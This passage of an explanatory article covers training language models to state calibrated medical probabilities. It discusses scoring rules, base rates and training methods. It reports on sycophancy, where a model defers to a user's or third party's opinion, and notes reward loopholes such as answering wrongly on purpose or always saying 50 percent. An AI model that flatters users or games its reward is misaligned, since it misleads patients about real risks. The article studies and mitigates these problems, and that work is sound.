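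Transferring these patterns from the model with Bayesian teaching to the other model raised the other model's score from 52 to 61 percent. The reverse transfer lowered the score of the model with Bayesian teaching from 77 to 61 percent. Better beliefs therefore explain only part of the advantage. Tsvilodub and colleagues also fed each model's decoded beliefs into an exact calculation. This raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant from 84 to just 86 percent for the model with Bayesian teaching, but from 69 to 78 percent for the other model, which therefore had useful information that it wasn't using.

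A medical model might have the same problem, encoding that tumours are rare but answering as though they weren't. But the "prior" in these tests was what the model had inferred about one user after four rounds, and nobody has shown that a population base rate works the same way inside a model. The tests also covered only one highly structured task.

Good recommendations didn't guarantee accurate probabilities, either. On average, the model trained with Bayesian teaching gave its chosen flight a probability of 74 percent, while the Bayesian Assistant gave its choice 46 percent. The 46 percent figure depends on how the researchers convert preferences into probabilities, but training on choices alone doesn't directly train a model to give accurate probabilities.

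### Rewarding consistency

BASIL, which measures sycophancy by checking a model's probabilities against each other, also provides a way to train models. Atwell and colleagues tried two training methods that don't require correct answers on a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters.

BayesSFT starts with the model's answers to problems with no opinion in the prompt. It keeps the 600 posteriors (200 from each of the three tasks) closest to what Bayes' rule gives from the model's other estimates, then trains the model to state those posteriors whether the prompt contains no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's. BayesDPO trains the model to prefer the more consistent of two candidate posteriors.

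Both methods significantly reduced Bayesian error, but their effect on sycophancy is less clear. The next table shows the shifts as implied ratios, where 1 means that an opinion had no effect.

| Training | How the model gave its estimate | User's opinion vs none | Third party's opinion vs none | User's vs third party's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Once | 3.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| BayesSFT | Once | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
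| BayesDPO | Once | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| None | Five samples | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| BayesSFT | Five samples | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| BayesDPO | Five samples | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

BayesSFT almost eliminated the extra weight the model gave to the user's opinion, but largely by making it defer to third parties too. With five samples, the user's opinion influenced the model more after BayesSFT than before. BayesDPO reduced the user's influence under both ways of asking, so it looks like the better method, although results from one very small model are weak evidence.

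If either method worked perfectly, the student would give a user's suspicion no weight, because the training target is the same whether or not the user gives an opinion. That would be a new error, since a suspicion can be evidence, as in the headache example, where it had a ratio of 3.

A reward for consistency could also teach a model to answer 50 percent to every question, which satisfies Bayes' rule exactly. Atwell and colleagues avoid this by calculating their targets from the model's answers before training. A developer who recalculated the targets from the model's latest answers during training would have to guard against it.

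### Rewarding probabilities that match what happened

Training on outcomes can teach a model that tumours are rare, which training for consistency can't. A proper scoring rule compares a stated probability with what happened, and its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The simplest is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

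Take a disease with a true probability of 2 percent. A model that always answers 30 percent has an average cost of

0.02 × (1 − 0.30)² + 0.98 × 0.30² = 0.098

A model that answers 2 percent has an average cost of

0.02 × (1 − 0.02)² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196

If the true probability is *p* and the model answers *q*, the average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, so no answer can reduce it. The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

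Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score to train a model to state its confidence. Developers of reasoning models usually reward correct answers and nothing else, which encourages confident guessing. The new reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

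A model gains nothing by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence, even though this would earn a perfect Brier score. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model states that probability honestly, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that probability honestly.

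Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. With the usual reward, the model got 63.0 percent right and had a calibration error of 0.37, meaning that its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the new reward, it got 62.1 percent right and its calibration error fell to 0.03. Prompting the model trained with the usual reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only to 0.34.

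### Why rare diseases are hard to learn

Under the Brier score, a model can tell a patient that the risk of a rare condition, such as a brain tumour, is ten times higher than it is and receive almost no extra penalty. If the true probability is 0.1 percent and the model answers 1 percent, the expected penalty rises by only 0.009², or 0.000081.

The logarithmic score is more sensitive to such errors. Its cost is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, and the average added cost of a wrong answer is

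*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

| True probability, % | Model's answer, % | Added Brier cost | Added logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 0.0784 | 0.276 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for answering 1 percent when the correct probability is 0.1 percent is about 970 times smaller than for answering 30 percent when it is 2 percent. Under the logarithmic score, it is only about 41 times smaller. The logarithmic score also penalises answering 0.1 percent when the correct probability is 1 percent about twice as heavily as the reverse error, which gives some protection to patients who have a rare disease.

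The logarithmic score has no upper limit on its penalty, so a model that answers 0 percent and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. Damani and colleagues show that this makes the score unsuitable for their combined reward. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50 percent chance of being right. Giving that answer with 50 percent confidence yields an average reward of 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. Giving an answer that is certainly wrong, with zero confidence, yields 0, so the model does better by being wrong on purpose. This incentive disappears if the question is how likely a tumour is, because the user has already chosen the hypothesis.

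Developers often limit the penalty by setting a floor on forecasts. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, treated every forecast below 0.1 percent as 0.1 percent. This floor is reasonable for politics and sport, but it equals the base rate in the headache example. A model gets the same score for "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 100,000", so the score doesn't reward it for distinguishing them.

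Turtel and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to forecast news events, using 7,076 questions and five scoring rules, and tested it on another 965 questions. The untrained model had a calibration error of 0.110. Training reduced this to 0.057 with the Brier score, 0.043 with the logarithmic score, and 0.045 with a rule designed to give more weight to errors at low probabilities. The Brier and logarithmic versions were about equally accurate overall. These results slightly favour the logarithmic score, but they provide little evidence about probabilities near 1 in 1,000, because 28.5 percent of the test events happened.

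The usual measure of calibration wouldn't reveal much about errors at very low probabilities. Turtel and colleagues, like Damani and colleagues, sort forecasts into ten groups, and the lowest group covers everything up to 10 percent. If a model told a thousand patients with a true risk of 0.1 percent that their risk was 1 percent, its measured error would be less than one percentage point.

### The training cases contain a prior too

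A proper scoring rule rewards probabilities that are accurate for the training cases. If those cases have an unrealistic mix of diseases, the model learns an unrealistic prior, and more effective training makes it match that prior more closely.

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions in which a patient names a disease and is right half the time. The model becomes well calibrated on them, so when it answers 90 percent, the patient has the disease in 90 percent of cases. The developer then releases it to people among whom the named disease has a base rate of 1 percent. The model's odds need the kind of correction that BASIL applies:

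corrected odds = model's odds × (real prior odds ÷ training prior odds)

An answer of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1. The model was trained with prior odds of 1 to 1, but the real prior odds are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 percent. The correction changes only the prior, not the strength of the evidence.

Atwell and colleagues adapted this correction from a method for computer classifiers that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. They found that correcting only the model's priors made its answers less consistent with Bayes' rule, but also correcting the posteriors to match made them more consistent.

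The formula assumes that symptoms are distributed the same way in training as in practice, both among patients with the disease and among those without it. Exam questions tend to break that assumption because they describe textbook cases. If symptoms distinguish the diseases more clearly in training than in practice, the model will overrate the evidence, and even 8 percent will be too high. Each disease also needs its own correction, since tumours might be far too common in exam questions and migraine far too rare.

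Researchers often train models on equal numbers of positive and negative examples to make efficient use of rare positive results. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, did this when they trained a model to predict whether altering a gene would strongly affect a cell. But if only 5 percent of such experiments really have a strong effect, an answer of 70 percent that was well calibrated on the balanced set should be about 11 percent.

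The news questions have a subtler version of the problem. In the training set, 27 percent of the events happened. After training, models gave low probabilities much more often, but they improved only slightly at giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't. Some of the gain in calibration may therefore come from learning that the answer to this kind of question is usually no, which is a real base rate but depends on how people wrote the questions.

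### A proposal: the same case with different priors

No published training set appears to vary both the base rate of a disease and whether the prompt names it, so this design is a proposal. Each patient's symptoms would appear in several versions, some stating or implying that the disease is rare in the patient's group and others that it is more common. At each base rate, one version would name no disease, another would have the patient ask about it, and another would mention it in a way that carries no information, such as on a poster in the waiting room.

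The table gives the target probabilities of a tumour in a patient with pain on waking, using the earlier illustrative ratios of 5 for the pain and 3 for the question.

| Base rate of a tumour | Nobody mentions a tumour, % | The patient asks about a tumour, % | A poster mentions tumours, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8 | 13 | 4.8 |

To reach these targets, a model has to give the base rate its full weight, adjust its estimate moderately for the question and not adjust it for the poster. A model that always ignores the patient or always agrees can't do this. Further versions could include the reason for the patient's suspicion, with a larger likelihood ratio for "the radiologist found a mass" than for "I read about it last night".

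Because the developer knows the target probability, the reward doesn't have to be a proper scoring rule. It could penalize the squared error in log odds, which is 9.3 for answering 30 percent instead of 2 percent and 5.3 for answering 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. An error about a rare disease would then matter during training. This wouldn't work with real outcomes, since an outcome of 0 or 1 has infinite log odds.

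Some evidence suggests that training towards known probabilities works. Sun and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 8B for estimates close to the correct posterior on tables of synthetic data, weather reports and written clinical notes, and its estimates improved in all three areas. The clinical notes came from a simulation in which experts had defined how diseases and symptoms were related, so the researchers could calculate each patient's probability of a respiratory infection.

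Better estimates didn't always produce better decisions, however. When the model gave its probability and its decision in separate conversations, much of the improvement in its probabilities didn't carry over to its decisions. Training on decisions alone improved the decisions but hardly changed the probabilities, while training on both improved the decisions and the probabilities. Similarly, in Qiu and colleagues' work on flight recommendations, Gemma was 55 percent accurate when they trained it to state the user's preferences and 76 percent accurate when they trained it to recommend flights.

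A training set for the headache question should therefore include ordinary replies as well as percentages. A model trained only on percentages might learn to answer "0.5 percent" when asked for a number but still write four alarming paragraphs in an ordinary reply. Judges could read each reply and estimate how likely a tumour seems, as Botas and colleagues' judges did for other claims, and the developer could compare those estimates with the target.

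### Where the numbers would come from

The accuracy of these targets depends on the figures used to calculate them. For headaches, primary care records like those that Ozawa and colleagues analysed supply base rates and likelihood ratios for some symptoms. For many other complaints, nobody has published both. Experts can fill the gaps with estimates, though Morgan and colleagues' survey shows that practitioners' estimates can be far from the evidence. Having a language model write the tables takes little work, but accuracy fell sharply in *MoBayes* when one model's table was applied to another model's patients.

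Bereket and Leskovec give the lack of any need for tables as a reason to train on outcomes. A hospital could score a model's probabilities against its patients' later diagnoses without knowing any likelihood ratios. But training this way is slow for rare diseases. If a tumour has a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and each batch contains 32 patients, the batch size Turtel and colleagues used, about 97 percent of batches would contain no tumour. Lower probabilities always score better in those batches, so only the occasional tumour pushes the model's estimates back up.

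The ratio for the question itself is the hardest figure to get, because researchers would have to link chatbot conversations to later diagnoses with the users' consent.

Base rates also change. Flu is more common in winter, and a new infection may not have existed when the model was trained. It therefore seems safer to train a model to use whatever base rate applies than to memorise a fixed one. Varying the base rate between otherwise identical training cases would encourage this, but the finished product would need a way to look up the current figure, because a user asking about a headache won't provide it.

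### Does the training carry over to other subjects?

The models that Qiu and colleagues trained on flights also improved at recommending hotels and products from an online shop, without retraining. After Bayesian teaching, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37 to 66 percent on hotels and from 54 to 73 percent on shopping. Training it directly on shopping gave 84 percent. The transfer is encouraging because an exact Bayesian program for a whole shop would be hard to write. But all three tasks involve inferring what somebody likes from their choices, which is very different from diagnosing a headache.

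Damani and colleagues tested the model they had trained on multi-paragraph questions under a wider change of subject, using six other sets of questions that included trivia, mathematics and science. Its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.46 for the conventionally trained model. The skill did transfer, but a model whose confidence is off by 21 points on a new subject is far too inaccurate to distinguish a 2 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk. On new subjects, it also gave contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 100 percent.

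Improving calibration can reduce accuracy. One version, which learned from 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training on mathematics, had the best calibration on other subjects. Its accuracy on those subjects was 44 percent, compared with 51 percent for the version without the examples.

Sun and colleagues trained a separate model for each subject, so their results don't show whether a model trained on weather would improve at medicine. The training did transfer to problems with different penalties for mistakes and, for the methods that included decisions, to problems with a third option, deferring the decision. To test transfer in the headache case, developers would need to leave some diseases out of training entirely, then check whether naming one of them changes the model's estimate by the right amount.

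### When the correction goes too far

A developer who worries mostly about false alarms could train a model to dismiss people who are ill. Laubrock found that post-training had already made several small models give a stated base rate between 1.3 and 3.9 times its proper weight. Even a weight of 1.3 can be dangerous. In the British records, a headache with cognitive symptoms had a likelihood ratio of 205 and meant a 7.2 percent chance of a brain tumour, which implies a base rate of about 1 in 2,600. Giving that base rate 1.3 times its proper weight lowers the estimate to about 0.7 percent, roughly a tenth of the correct figure.

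The training algorithm can cause the same error, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Bereket and Leskovec found this with GRPO, a popular method for training reasoning models. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group.

To see why the division matters, suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of a disease and the model gives two answers, 10 percent and 1 percent. If the patient is healthy, 1 percent has the better Brier score, by 0.0099. If the patient has the disease, 10 percent scores better, by 0.17. Healthy patients are nine times as common, but the second difference is 17 times as large, so the correct answer of 10 percent scores better on average. Dividing by the spread of the scores makes the two differences the same size. The 1 percent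 answer is then favored overall because it scores better nine times out of ten, and training pushes the estimate down.

In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, which used the logarithmic score, GRPO drove every probability below 50 percent to 1 percent, the lowest value the model could give. Leaving out the division cut the calibration error from 0.24 to 0.002 in the simulation and from 0.29 to 0.04 on the gene experiments. *AlphaBet* (2026), a study of forecasting models, found the same distortion with both the Brier and the logarithmic score. Accuracy hardly changed in either study, so a developer who checked only whether the model's leading answer was right would have missed the distortion.

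Simulated patients create another risk if their suggestions are always wrong, as they are in many tests of sycophancy, which aim to see whether the model gives in. A model trained on such patients would learn that the disease a patient names is never the right one, and would then discount a woman who recognises her recurrent urinary infection or a parent who says this illness is different. The patients used in training need to be right roughly as often as real patients are, and some need to be right about a rare disease.

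Overall accuracy can't reveal this kind of failure. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a model that tells everyone with a headache that they don't have a tumour is right 99.9 percent of the time. Developers need to examine patients with tumours separately and check that the model's probabilities rise when the evidence is strong, as it is after a seizure. They also need enough patients to check whether low probabilities are accurate. If the model gives 1,000 people a 1 percent risk, about ten should have a tumour. If their true risk is 0.1 percent, only about one will. At that lower risk, a test with only 100 patients would usually find no tumours, and it couldn't reliably distinguish the two risks.
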